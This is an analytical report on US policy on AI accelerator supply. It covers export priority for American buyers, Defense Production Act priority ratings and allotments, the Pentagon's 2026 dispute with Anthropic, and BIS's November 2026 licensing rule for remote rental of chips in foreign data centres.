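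Many American buyers, however, are waiting for Blackwells. Cancelling an H200 sale helps them only if the H200's parts, or the factory time to make them, can be used for Blackwells instead. An H200 uses one large processor die and six stacks of memory, and a Blackwell B200 uses two dies and eight stacks. Cancelling production of 100,000 H200s would therefore allow 50,000 more B200s if dies are the scarce part, or up to 75,000 if memory is scarce and there are spare dies. If testing is the bottleneck, the gain depends on how long each type of chip takes to test.

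Both calculations assume that suppliers can switch from one product to the other. The H200 and B200 use closely related TSMC processes and similar memory, but their packaging is different. Switching also takes months, because TSMC starts work on wafers long before the chips are ready to use. A finished H200 can't be turned into a B200, so blocking its export doesn't increase the supply of Blackwell chips. BIS's condition on foundry capacity targets the earlier stage, when the capacity can still go to either chip. Rubin uses a newer process and newer memory, so its buyers would gain even less from a cancelled H200.

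Some American customers don't have the electricity to run more chips. A company with a fixed amount of power may also prefer to wait for a better chip. An H200 draws up to 700 watts and a B200 about 1,000, so 10 megawatts, ignoring cooling and other equipment, could run about 14,300 H200s or 10,000 B200s. The H200s would have a combined TPP of 226 million and the B200s 360 million, about 60% more. Filling that site with H200s that had been meant for China could leave the owner worse off than waiting a few months for B200s.

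The quantities are also modest. At an assumed price of $25,000 each, the nearly 880,000 chips that the US government approved for China would have been worth about $22 billion, or less than three weeks of Nvidia's data-centre sales at its October 2026 rate. Americans would have gained at most a slightly shorter wait, and probably less, because most of the chips were an older model. Individual buyers could still have noticed the difference, since an extra 2,000 H200s would have greatly helped a university waiting for 500.

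Nvidia had shipped so few H200 chips to China before it halted sales there that any effect of the halt on American waiting times would have been too small to see.

Over several years, sales to China could instead increase the supply of chips for Americans. If Nvidia expected large Chinese sales, it could order more capacity from TSMC and SK hynix, and some of that capacity might later serve American buyers. This effect would be smaller while suppliers are already building as fast as they can.

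### How companies could get around the rules

Americans could have used the GAIN AI Act to block competitors. Because one late order counted as a backlog, a small company could have ordered 100 chips it barely needed and put a licence for 75,000 at risk. An American AI developer that competed with a Chinese one would have had a strong reason to do this. The bill required BIS to write rules on bad-faith requests, but only for requests under the right of first refusal, and its definition of a backlog didn't mention bad faith.

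The right of first refusal could also have been worth money. Nvidia charges less for its chips than buyers would pay, so an American trader could have bought chips offered to China and resold them to another American at a profit. The bill did not require buyers to keep or use the chips. A non-refundable deposit would have discouraged speculative orders, but also hurt small buyers with little cash.

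Sellers had ways round the bill too. It didn't count an order as late if the seller filled it within standard lead times, which get longer in a shortage. If every customer for a B300 waits 40 weeks, a seller could claim that 40 weeks is standard and that it has no backlog. BIS's rule has the same weakness, because it allows for "normal lead times" without saying whether that means before or during the shortage.

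The Senate bill counted as backlog only requests that the licence applicant had received. Many Americans order from server makers, so Nvidia might have had no backlog under this definition while Super Micro's customers waited for months. A distributor with no American customers could also have applied for the licence. The House bill counted a request from any American and didn't specify who had to receive it, which might have made the rule harder to avoid.

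Sellers could also have used prices to get around the rules. Both bills prohibited them from giving foreign buyers better prices than Americans, but not from charging foreign buyers more. Suppose Nvidia sold H200s for $20,000 in the United States and offered a batch to a Chinese company for $25,000. The House bill let Americans buy the batch only on the terms of the offer. Most would have placed an ordinary order at $20,000 instead, and Nvidia could then have told BIS that no American had wanted the chips. The backlog test would still have applied if ordinary orders took too long. The Senate bill didn't specify the price at which Americans could claim the chips, so BIS would have had to settle that in its regulations.

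BIS's rule depends heavily on what the seller tells officials, though it has no right of first refusal that anyone could exploit. The condition on foundry capacity is particularly hard to check, because BIS would need to know what TSMC would have made without the Chinese order. Even Nvidia and TSMC, which have the production schedules, may not know for certain. The volume cap is easier to enforce, since BIS can compare it with shipping and customs records.

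### The case for a legal priority, and against it

Supporters can argue that a priority rule is better targeted than a ban because it stops exports only while American buyers are waiting. If a seller has more H200s than American buyers want, it can certify that it has no backlog and export them after a delay of only a few weeks.

During a shortage, though, the GAIN AI Act would have been close to a ban. A seller would have had to look 12 months ahead and consider anything it had told investors, and Nvidia has told investors that it expects demand to exceed supply until at least January 2028. Nvidia could have argued that H200 sales weren't the cause of the shortage, but it would still have had to certify that it had no current backlog for comparable chips, and the bill penalised misrepresentation. Cautious lawyers might have advised against applying for a licence. Some supporters would have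 welcomed that, since the September amendment set out a policy of refusing licences for the most powerful chips.

Opponents object that the bill dealt with the wrong shortage. Brookings argued that to keep the American lead in AI, the government should concentrate on clean energy for data centres, on attracting engineers and on innovation. This argument is good where data centres lack power, but much weaker for a start-up or university that has space and electricity and can't get chips. Congress could also have done both, because giving Americans first refusal on chips doesn't prevent the construction of power stations.

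Nvidia's main objection is that losing Chinese customers would strengthen Chinese chip makers. The act would have added to the obstacles Nvidia already faced in China. In August 2026 the company reported that the Chinese government was itself restricting sales of some H200 products, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026).

The act might also have done little for the small buyers its sponsors wanted to help. A large cloud company could have claimed every chip on offer, and BIS couldn't have reserved any for a university. Small buyers would at least have learned from a public notice that chips were available, and they could have asked for part of a batch. But a university would have had only 15 business days to ask for the chips and another 15 to take material steps towards buying them, which is very little time to get a grant approved.

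Banks's latest effort, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China whether or not an American buyer is waiting, so it doesn't need to define a backlog. Its drawback compared with a priority rule is that the ban would continue even if the shortage ended and Nvidia had chips it couldn't sell at home.

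## Priority ratings under the Defense Production Act

Under the Defense Production Act, the federal government can move an order ahead of others by giving it a priority rating. The GAIN AI Act would have held back exports while Americans waited for chips, but it would have let sellers decide which Americans to serve first. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) calls the power to rate orders the act's "workhorse". The government uses it regularly for defence purchases, including software and IT services.

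Officials designed the system for factories. An order for accelerators fits it fairly well, but a rented cluster or an AI model doesn't.

### The powers in section 101

Section 101(a) gives the president two powers. The priority power lets him require a company to accept a contract and perform it before others, if he considers this "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". The allocation power lets him divide materials, services and facilities among different uses. The act defines national defence to include energy production, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure.

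Section 101(b), quoted in the preamble to the Department of the Interior's *Interior Priorities and Allocation System* (2026), sets a harder test for controlling how a material is distributed across the civilian market. The government must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that defence needs can't be met any other way without causing "appreciable hardship" there.

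The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) says any use of the priority and allocation powers requires a finding of scarcity. The statute's wording supports a narrower reading, because it mentions only the general distribution of a material, and agencies rate individual orders every day without such a finding. An agency could probably rate an order for 2,000 accelerators without declaring accelerators scarce, but the government would need the finding to divide up Nvidia's whole output.

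Neither power lets the government set prices. The original 1950 act also let the president fix prices and requisition property, but Congress let those powers expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. A supplier can't charge more for a rated order than for a comparable unrated one. In a shortage this is valuable to the rated buyer, who pays Nvidia's ordinary price for a chip that other customers might pay much more to get sooner.

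### Who can rate an order

The president has delegated his powers under the Act to several departments, each for its own field. Commerce handles most industrial goods, including accelerators, through the Defense Priorities and Allocations System (15 CFR part 700). BIS, which also handles export licensing, runs this system and authorises the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the General Services Administration to rate orders for approved programmes, such as military aircraft or electronics. A company can't rate its own order just because it is urgent. An AI lab or a university would need an agency to rate its order, or would need to be filling a rated contract.

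Priority ratings have two levels, DO and DX. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Priorities and Allocations*, DX orders take priority over DO orders, which take priority over unrated orders. Orders with the same rating rank equally. DX is for the most urgent programmes, and only the secretary or deputy secretary of defense can approve it for a Pentagon programme.

A rated order must include the rating, a code for the programme, a signature and a required delivery date, which can't be "as soon as possible". It must also include a statement, set out in the Code of Federal Regulations, that the order is "certified for national defense use" and that the supplier has to follow the system's rules.

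Other departments use the same design. The Interior Department's rule was due for publication on 4 December 2026 and took effect on publication, before public comment. It covers energy under the department's control, and Interior took the rule almost unchanged from the Department of Energy. Its chapters follow much the same order as those in Commerce's rule, from placing rated orders and special assistance to allocation, compliance and appeals. Interior received the authority through an executive order and cites the national energy emergency that President Trump declared in January 2025.

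Interior can't use this rule to rate a data centre's accelerators, but it could still affect when the data centre opens. A power station and a data centre may be waiting for transformers from the same factory. If the power station's order has a rating, the factory may have to build its transformer first, and the data centre's chips could arrive before it has electricity to run them. A data centre that buys its electricity from that power station would benefit from the rating.

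### Accepting, refusing and rescheduling

A supplier must normally accept every rated order and fill it regardless of its other commitments. It has 15 working days to answer a DO order and 10 to answer a DX order. If it refuses an order, it must give its reasons in writing. Orders for emergency preparedness can require an answer within hours.

Commerce's rules require a supplier to refuse a delivery date it can't meet and offer the earliest date it can. Being busy with unrated orders isn't an acceptable reason to refuse. A supplier also can't accept a DO order for a date that would delay a DO or DX order it has already accepted. For a DX order, the only scheduling conflict that justifies refusing the date is with a DX order it has already accepted.

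In other cases the supplier may refuse if it wants to:

- The buyer won't meet the supplier's regular terms of sale or payment.
- The supplier doesn't sell the item or perform the service.
- The supplier makes the item only for its own use and has sold none for two years.
- The buyer is a private company that makes the same item itself.

Rozenshtein points out that Commerce can override the first two of these grounds.

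The supplier has to change its schedule only as much as is needed to meet the delivery dates of rated orders. If two orders of the same rank conflict, the one with the earlier delivery date goes first. If the dates are the same, the order the supplier received first takes priority. Wilfully breaking the rules is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The act protects a supplier from claims for damages when its compliance makes another delivery late, so a cloud company whose Nvidia chips arrived late because of a rated order would probably get no compensation from Nvidia.

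### Rated orders at a sold-out chip maker

Suppose a manufacturer ships 10,000 accelerators a month and has sold the next year's output to unrated customers. It then receives a DX order for 2,000 and a DO order for 3,000, both due by the end of the second month.

The maker can fill both rated orders from month two's output, so the DX order's higher rank makes no difference. Other customers get 5,000 chips that month instead of 10,000. The missing 5,000 take up the first half of month three, so everyone behind the rated orders waits half a month longer until the maker can raise production or somebody cancels.

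If the DX order is for 9,000 chips, only 1,000 of the DO order can arrive on time. The other 2,000 come from the first chips made in month three.

| | No rated orders | DX 2,000, DO 3,000 | DX 9,000, DO 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DX chips delivered in month two | 0 | 2,000 | 9,000 |
| DO chips delivered in month two | 0 | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Unrated chips delivered in month two | 10,000 | 5,000 | 0 |
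| Unrated chips delivered in month three | 10,000 | 10,000 | 8,000 |
| Extra wait for unrated customers | None | Half a month | 1.2 months |

If the large DX order comes first, the maker knows it can't deliver 3,000 DO chips in month two and has to offer a later date. If the DO order comes first, the maker accepts it in good faith, but the DX order then takes priority over it, and the DO customer, perhaps another part of the Pentagon, gets its chips late.

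The rules don't cover which unrated customers have to wait. Nvidia could delay them all equally, or give the remaining 5,000 chips to the customers it most wants to keep.

### Passing the rating to suppliers

A company with a rated order must put the same rating on its own orders for the parts it needs. Commerce's rules give the example of a company with a DO order for a navigation system, which must use a DO rating to buy the semiconductors for it. A server maker with a rated order from the Pentagon would likewise rate its order to Nvidia, and Nvidia would rate its orders for memory and packaging. Otherwise, the Pentagon's order would have priority at the server maker but not at Nvidia.

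Suppliers don't have to obey priority ratings at factories outside the United States. TSMC must follow them in Arizona but not in Taiwan, and SK hynix doesn't have to follow them in South Korea. The Pentagon has voluntary arrangements with some allied governments, including South Korea's, under which each side asks its companies to favour the other's defence orders. A rating on accelerators would therefore mostly move finished chips from one Nvidia customer to another and do little to increase the number of chips.

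If the system breaks down, a company or agency can ask BIS for special priorities assistance, using a form listed as an appendix to the rules in the eCFR's *Defense Priorities and Allocations System*. BIS can help find another supplier or settle a conflict between two rated orders. In the example, if another agency also had a DX order for 9,000 chips due in month two, BIS could ask both agencies how urgent their needs were and tell the maker how to schedule the two orders.

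### Allocation orders

*Revisions to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulations* (2014), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), sets out the current procedures for allocation orders. BIS can require a supplier to reserve some capacity for rated orders (a set-aside), to do or stop doing something (a directive), or to supply no more than a maximum quantity for a particular use (an allotment). BIS is meant to use these orders only when ratings can't meet defence needs or would cause severe, prolonged disruption to the civilian economy. Allocation orders take precedence over rated orders.

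Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, who found that presidents had barely used this power since the Korean War. But in August 2026 BIS issued a directive for two kinds of industrial scrap, tungsten waste and black mass (the powder left after shredding old batteries). According to Baker McKenzie, Americans who sell these materials must allocate 100% of their monthly sales to US persons unless BIS makes an exception. The order lasts until 27 August 2027. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Restricts Exports of Black Mass Tungsten Waste and Scrap* (2026) warns that permission to export under the order doesn't replace an export licence.

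The scrap order favours American buyers more strongly than anything in the GAIN AI Act, since it applies even if no American is waiting, and it needed only a presidential finding, not a new law. The president could try the same with accelerators. He could easily show that they are scarce, but it would be harder to show that the armed forces couldn't get enough of them any other way, because a few rated orders would probably meet their needs. The scrap order restricts exports from the United States, so a similar order would also miss the many Nvidia chips that go directly from Taiwan to foreign customers.

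### Why ratings inflate

Suppose agencies put DO ratings on 25,000 accelerators due in a month when the maker can ship only 10,000. Filling the rated orders would take two and a half months, so an agency that can't wait asks for the higher DX rating. If agencies get DX ratings for 15,000 accelerators, those orders alone take a month and a half to fill, and someone proposes a third level above DX. Each agency gains from a higher rating while the delay falls mostly on other agencies, and nothing in the system limits the total number of accelerators that can be rated.

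In 1941 and 1942, the US Army and Navy Munitions Board rated military orders from A-1 down to A-10, with A-1 divided into ten grades, from A-1-a to A-1-j. Officers wanted the top grade for their own projects, and so many of them got it that steel mill managers could no longer tell which A-1-a order to fill first. In the summer of 1942 the government added a series of AA ratings above A-1-a, with AAA for emergencies. Orders that had been first in line dropped back, though no one had decided they mattered less, and officers began asking for the new ratings too.

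Ratings also did not match orders to the metal available. A factory with a high rating could stockpile steel for tanks it wouldn't build for months, while another stood idle for lack of a few tonnes.

The War Production Board, the civilian agency in charge of industrial mobilisation, announced a replacement, the Controlled Materials Plan, in November 1942. The plan covered steel, copper and aluminium and took effect in stages between April and July 1943. The armed services and the agencies representing shipping, allied countries and civilians stated each quarter how much of each metal they needed, and the board cut their claims to match expected production. Each agency then divided its allotment among its main contractors, who passed part of theirs to subcontractors. Mills filled orders that carried an allotment number before others.

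Applied to a month's output of 10,000 accelerators, it might have worked like this:

| Claimant | Chips claimed | Chips allotted |
|---|---|---|
| Armed forces | 9,000 | 5,000 |
| Government research | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Civilian users | 7,000 | 3,000 |
| Total | 20,000 | 10,000 |

Suppose the armed forces want to give one laboratory an extra 1,000 chips. Under a system of ratings, they would ask for a higher rating, and other customers would wait longer. Under allotments, they would have to take the chips from one of their own projects, and they are better placed than a chip maker to know which project can spare them.

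The plan depended on estimates from the agencies, which had an obvious reason to claim too much. Tracing metal from the mill to the finished tank also took a great deal of paperwork. The government still used ratings for other goods and to decide timing. But the method worked well enough that officials revived it in 1951, during the Korean War, to divide metals between military and civilian production. Today's allotment orders are a simpler version of it.

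The modern rating system has some protection against ratings inflation. It has only two levels, agencies can rate orders only for approved programmes, and buyers can't use a rating to get more than they need or to get it sooner than necessary. For accelerators, the main protection is the size of the market. At an assumed $25,000 each, 100,000 chips for the Pentagon would cost $2.5 billion, about two days of Nvidia's data-centre sales at the October 2026 rate.

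That protection would disappear if the government decided that commercial AI counted as national defence and let agencies rate the orders of the largest cloud companies and AI labs. Nvidia's five largest customers could then take an even larger share of its chips, everyone else would have to wait, and the five would soon be competing for DX ratings.

### Rated orders for rented computing power

Section 101 covers services as well as materials, so it applies to rented computing power, which for years fell outside export law because that law grew up around shipments of goods. In practice, though, rated orders are harder for cloud companies to fill than for chip makers. A chip maker can change the order in which it delivers chips, but a cloud company's accelerators are already in use. Even if a rated order gives a start date, the company may have to take accelerators away from existing customers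 when that date comes.

Commerce's rules require a supplier to give rated orders preference, even if it has to divert services it is already performing for unrated customers. Suppose a cloud company has 20,000 accelerators, of which 12,000 are on long-term reservations, 5,000 are on demand and 3,000 are on spot contracts. It receives a DO-rated order for 6,000 of them for 90 days. The company chooses which customers lose capacity, and its cheapest option is to take back all 3,000 spot accelerators and 3,000 of the on-demand ones. An order for 10,000 would take all the spot and on-demand accelerators and 2,000 from customers with reservations.

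These customers lose more than a chip buyer whose order is delayed. A buyer whose accelerators arrive half a month late can still use them for years. The customers who give up 6,000 accelerators for 90 days lose about 13 million accelerator-hours, which the cloud company can't make up later because compute can't be stored. They would have to rent elsewhere, if they could find capacity, and a training run that lost a quarter of its chips might stop altogether.

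Advance notice makes a large difference. If the reservations last a year and end at even intervals, about 1,000 of the 12,000 accelerators come free each month. With three months' warning, the cloud company could set aside 3,000 as contracts expired and interrupt half as many current customers. The customers next in line for that capacity would still miss out, but they wouldn't have work in progress.

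The exception for goods and services that a company produces only for itself would favour companies that keep their compute to themselves. A company that has used its accelerators only for its own models for the past two years could refuse a rated order for them. If it has rented some out in that time, it must accept rated orders up to that amount. A company that has used 70,000 accelerators itself and rented out 30,000 could therefore keep its own 70,000 and fill the whole rated order from the 30,000 it rents to customers.

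A cloud company that received a rated order could not automatically use the rating to buy more accelerators. Buyers need specific permission to rate orders for production equipment, which includes expensive, long-lasting machines used to provide a service. A server full of accelerators seems to fit that description. The company could ask BIS for permission, but until it was granted, the rated order would only move existing capacity from one customer to another.

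### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Ratings can also apply to AI models. Rozenshtein describes a rated order for a model as putting the government first in line for the same product everyone else gets. Because a model answers most requests in seconds, this would matter mainly at busy times, when the developer would have to hold back other customers' requests or lower their limits. AI companies already sell that kind of priority, so an agency could often buy it without a rating.

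The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 was over how the military could use the company's AI model, Claude. Anthropic's military contract prohibited its use for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use" within 180 days. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026), citing people familiar with the matter, reported that officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act if the company didn't accept the government's terms by that Friday. The Associated Press's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) also reported a threat to declare the company a supply-chain risk.

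The Pentagon wasn't short of access to Claude. It wanted access on different terms, and lawyers disagree about whether the act can provide that.

Much depends on whether Claude without the restrictions is the same product. The government could argue that it is, since the model would be identical and only the contract would change. Anthropic could argue that its restrictions are part of the service and that it doesn't sell an unrestricted version to anyone. A supplier may refuse a rated order for something it doesn't supply, and Baker argues that Congress should have said so clearly if it meant to make companies accept orders for products they don't normally make. Other agencies, including the Department of Homeland Security, have read the law more broadly.

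Anthropic might also have refused the order under the exception for buyers who won't accept a supplier's regular terms of sale. But Commerce could have overridden that refusal, or the government could have used the allocation power, which lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. Rozenshtein thinks this wording arguably favours the government, although Charlie Bullock, another lawyer who has studied how the act applies to AI, thought neither side had "a slam dunk".

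Commerce's rules weaken the allocation argument because they reserve allocation for cases where supply is too small or where ratings would badly disrupt the economy, and a disagreement over what a customer may do with a model isn't a shortage. The government could change those rules, but it would be using a power meant for dividing scarce goods to settle the terms of a contract.

The Pentagon would have had a weaker case if it had demanded that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its safety restrictions, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. Rozenshtein compares this with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, which one magistrate judge refused to order. The FBI relied on a much vaguer law, so the Pentagon would have had a stronger case than the FBI. But Anthropic could have argued that forced retraining violated its right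 to free speech, a question that courts haven't settled.

The government didn't issue an order, so the courts never had to decide. By that Friday, Lawfare reported, the administration had apparently dropped the threat and instead declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, with a six-month transition in which the company would keep serving the military. Anthropic promised to challenge any such designation in court. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* described agencies ending their work with the company in the following days. The two measures are hard to reconcile, since the Defense Production Act would have forced Anthropic to supply the military because its model was essential, while the designation treated the model as a danger to the military.

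The threat could have worked even without an order. Rozenshtein notes that other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, although outsiders cannot tell how much the act influenced them. Cloud companies could face similar pressure, because they also restrict how customers use their services, and an agency could treat those restrictions as terms the government can change.

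### Has anyone rated an order for AI compute?

There is no public record of an agency using a priority rating to get accelerators, cloud capacity or a model ahead of commercial customers. The government's best-known use of the act on AI companies was President Biden's 2023 executive order, since rescinded, which required them to report on how they trained and tested their models. That order used the act's power to collect information and didn't change who got chips.

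The lack of a public record is only weak evidence that no rated orders exist, because agencies don't publish a list of them. The Pentagon routinely puts DO ratings on equipment orders, and some of the servers it has bought this way probably contained accelerators. A rated order large enough to delay Nvidia's biggest customers would be harder to keep secret, since those customers would ask why their chips were late.

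### When the powers expire

Congress has to renew most of the act periodically. Those provisions now appear to expire on 11 December 2026, a week after Interior's new rule is due to be published. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) recorded an extension to 30 September 2026 in the previous year's defence bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), an August draft, moved the date to 11 December. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), President Trump signed the stopgap spending law on 2 September, which also funds the government until 11 December.

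The act has lapsed before, from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in the autumn of 2025. During a lapse, the Pentagon would still have some way to get its orders filled first, because Commerce's rules also rely on older laws, including part of the Selective Service Act, that cover supplies for the armed forces. Civilian agencies would be more restricted in rating new orders, including the energy orders that Interior's rule covers. The act's protection from damages claims doesn't expire.

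A House bill, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026, would renew the expiring powers until 30 September 2031 and narrow the priority power. The president could use it only in response to a national emergency he has declared, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. A House committee approved the bill 41–0 in April, but it had no Senate counterpart as of mid-August, and it will die if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027. The limit might not restrict a president much. Trump declared the energy emergency behind Interior's rule on his first day back in office, and he could declare another over the supply of AI chips.

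## Renting chips remotely: the gap in export law and the rule of November 2026

Export law, unlike the Defense Production Act, covers items (goods, software and technical information) rather than services. For years, a Chinese company that couldn't buy advanced accelerators could rent them abroad, and BIS's published position was that selling computing power over a network needed no licence. In November 2026 BIS began requiring licences for chips in foreign data centres that provide Chinese companies with large amounts of compute.

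### What a rule about goods assumes

Export licences suit goods such as machine tools. A machine tool crosses a border, where customs officers can inspect it, and goes to a named company, the consignee, which officials can check in advance. Its use also tends not to change, since a factory that buys a lathe to make car parts will probably still be making car parts with it next year.

Checks on chip shipments can miss customers who rent the chips remotely. Suppose a company in Shenzhen rents 1,000 H100s in a Japanese data centre for six months. The chips went from Taiwan to Japan a year earlier and don't move again, so customs officers have nothing to inspect. The Japanese operator was the consignee, and the Shenzhen company doesn't appear on the shipping papers. When the six months end, the operator can rent the same chips to a hospital in Osaka or another Chinese company the same day.

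The operator may not know who its real customers are either. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) points out that cloud companies share machines among customers and move work between sites, and that intermediaries can hide who is using the computing power.

A company that rents chips can't resell them, and the operator can cut off its access. But a model trained on rented chips is just as good as one trained on chips the company owns, and the company can copy the model's weights home when training ends.

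### The old guidance on cloud computing

BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned, in a passage quoted by WilmerHale, that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". It treated hosted software similarly, so an American company could let foreigners use a program on its server as long as they couldn't download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

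The guidance mattered much more after October 2022, when BIS began restricting sales of AI chips to China. A year later BIS extended the restrictions to chips sold anywhere "for an entity" with a Chinese headquarters or ultimate parent. But BIS didn't say whether "for" covered chips that a Malaysian company bought and then rented to a Chinese one, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. Many cloud companies assumed it didn't.

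### How much Chinese companies rent

Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of advanced AI chips, well above their usual economic rank. National Law Review attributes this largely to data centres built to sell compute to China, though some of the chips were probably being sent on to China.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has estimated that chips rented remotely by Chinese companies provide about 24% of China's AI compute. The figure is approximate because rental contracts are private and foreign operators generally didn't have to tell the US government who their customers were. It also doesn't show how many of the rentals are large enough to need a licence under the new rule.

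### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, is the best-known case in this trade and has reportedly acquired more than 136,000 Nvidia GPUs since 2023 (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request*, 2026). If all of them were H100s, their combined total processing performance (TPP) would be about 2.15 billion, or 180 times the threshold in the November 2026 rule.

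US authorities began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 for possible export-control violations. In May 2025 Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and Nvidia put the company on its internal "no sell" list the next month. The Justice Department later took the lead in the criminal investigation, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026).

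On 23 November 2026, BIS added Megaspeed and six related companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List, its trade blacklist. Suppliers now need a licence to send them anything covered by the EAR, and BIS will presume that it should refuse applications. BIS based the listing on a "significant risk" that the companies were, or would become, involved in diverting advanced chips. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that BIS did not say a diversion had happened.

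The main accusations remain unproven. Officials suspect Megaspeed of diverting chips to China and its founder, Alice Huang, of having links to Chinese intelligence. The company says that it obeys US export controls and that Huang left in August 2025. China has called the spying claim "groundless", according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

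The accusations also concern diversion, which is different from renting. If Megaspeed sent restricted chips into China without a licence, it broke the law under any interpretation. Whether a cloud company like Megaspeed could legally keep its chips in Malaysia and rent them to Chinese customers before November 2026 depends on how the 2023 rule is interpreted, which is disputed.

The blacklisting had little effect on Megaspeed's supply of new Nvidia chips, since Nvidia had already stopped selling to the company. It also binds other suppliers, including resellers of Nvidia's products, but it doesn't take away the chips Megaspeed already has. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, asked why the Commerce Department had taken so long to act, and Democratic lawmakers opened an inquiry into what influence Nvidia had had over the investigation.

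### When chips in a data centre need a licence

BIS released its remote-access rule a week before it blacklisted Megaspeed, and the rule took effect on 19 November. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). WilmerHale took this as a sign that government departments had disagreed about whether to issue it. BIS will accept comments until 19 January 2027, but companies must comply in the meantime.

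The new control, section 744.24 of the EAR, is an end-use control, which means it requires a licence because of how an item will be used, whatever country it is going to. A seller needs a licence to ship advanced chips, or computers containing them, if it knows they are going to a data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. The same applies to access by companies from Macau and the other arms-embargoed countries in Group D:5, which has 24 members according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). As with direct sales, a company with a Chinese ultimate parent counts as Chinese.

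The control covers data centres in any foreign country. A server maker in Taiwan may need a licence to supply a data centre in Finland, although Finland isn't one of the five countries where BIS now licenses most purchases. The exemption for American-owned buyers in the five countries doesn't apply to this control, so a Texan cloud company needs a licence to serve a large Chinese customer from Malaysia.

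Sellers can't use the usual licence exceptions unless BIS allows it. They also can't rely on the "de minimis" rules, which normally exempt a foreign-made product from US controls if only a small part of its value comes from controlled American content. Putting an Nvidia chip inside a foreign-made server therefore doesn't avoid the control if the seller knows about the prohibited use.

BIS will judge applications case by case, which on paper gives large Chinese renters a better chance than Chinese buyers. A Chinese company that wants 1,000 B200s for its own data centre in Malaysia faces a presumption of denial, but if a Malaysian operator applies to buy the same chips and rent them to that company, BIS will judge the application on its merits. The difference may be deliberate, since an operator can switch off a renter's access, but chips are hard to take back from a buyer.

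### What 12 million TPP amounts to

National Law Review converted the threshold into hardware:

| Hardware | Approximate TPP of each | Number needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

These are small quantities for a modern data centre. At 700 watts each, 758 H100s draw about half a megawatt, not counting cooling. In May 2025 BIS advised exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, enough to power about 14,000 H100s.

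The threshold applies to the computing power the data centre provides to Chinese companies, not to its total size. An operator with 50,000 H100s can rent 700 of them to a Chinese company without reaching it, while one with only 800 exceeds it by renting them all to that company.

BIS adds up compute across "linked data centres", which are sites networked so that they share resources, balance work and copy data as a single system. A site with 400 H100s provides about 6.3 million TPP, which is below the threshold. If an operator links two such sites and a Chinese company uses both, the total is 12.7 million and the control applies. An ordinary data connection can be enough, because BIS counts digital links as well as physical ones.

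An operator could keep the sites below the threshold by separating them. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider whether to isolate the compute that serves Chinese customers. Separating the sites would make it harder to train one model on all 800 chips, because the chips must constantly exchange results during training. It would matter much less to a customer using a finished model to answer users' questions.

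The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also left it unclear whether operators must add separate Chinese customers together, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). BIS referred to compute for "companies" in one part of its explanation and for "an entity" in another. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 400 H100s at one site, each has 6.3 million TPP and together they have 12.7 million. A cautious operator would add them together, because otherwise one group could divide a large order among several companies that appear unrelated.

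### Capacity or use over time

Because TPP is a speed, the threshold depends on how much computing power a customer can use at once, not on how much computing the customer does over time.

Two customers can therefore do the same amount of work and be treated differently. A customer that rents 750 H100s for a year and one that rents 7,500 for a little over five weeks each use about 39,000 chip-weeks. The first has access to 11.9 million TPP, just under the threshold, while the second has access to 119 million, about ten times the threshold. An operator that gave a Chinese company 800 H100s for a single night would also exceed the threshold, if the words mean what they appear to mean.

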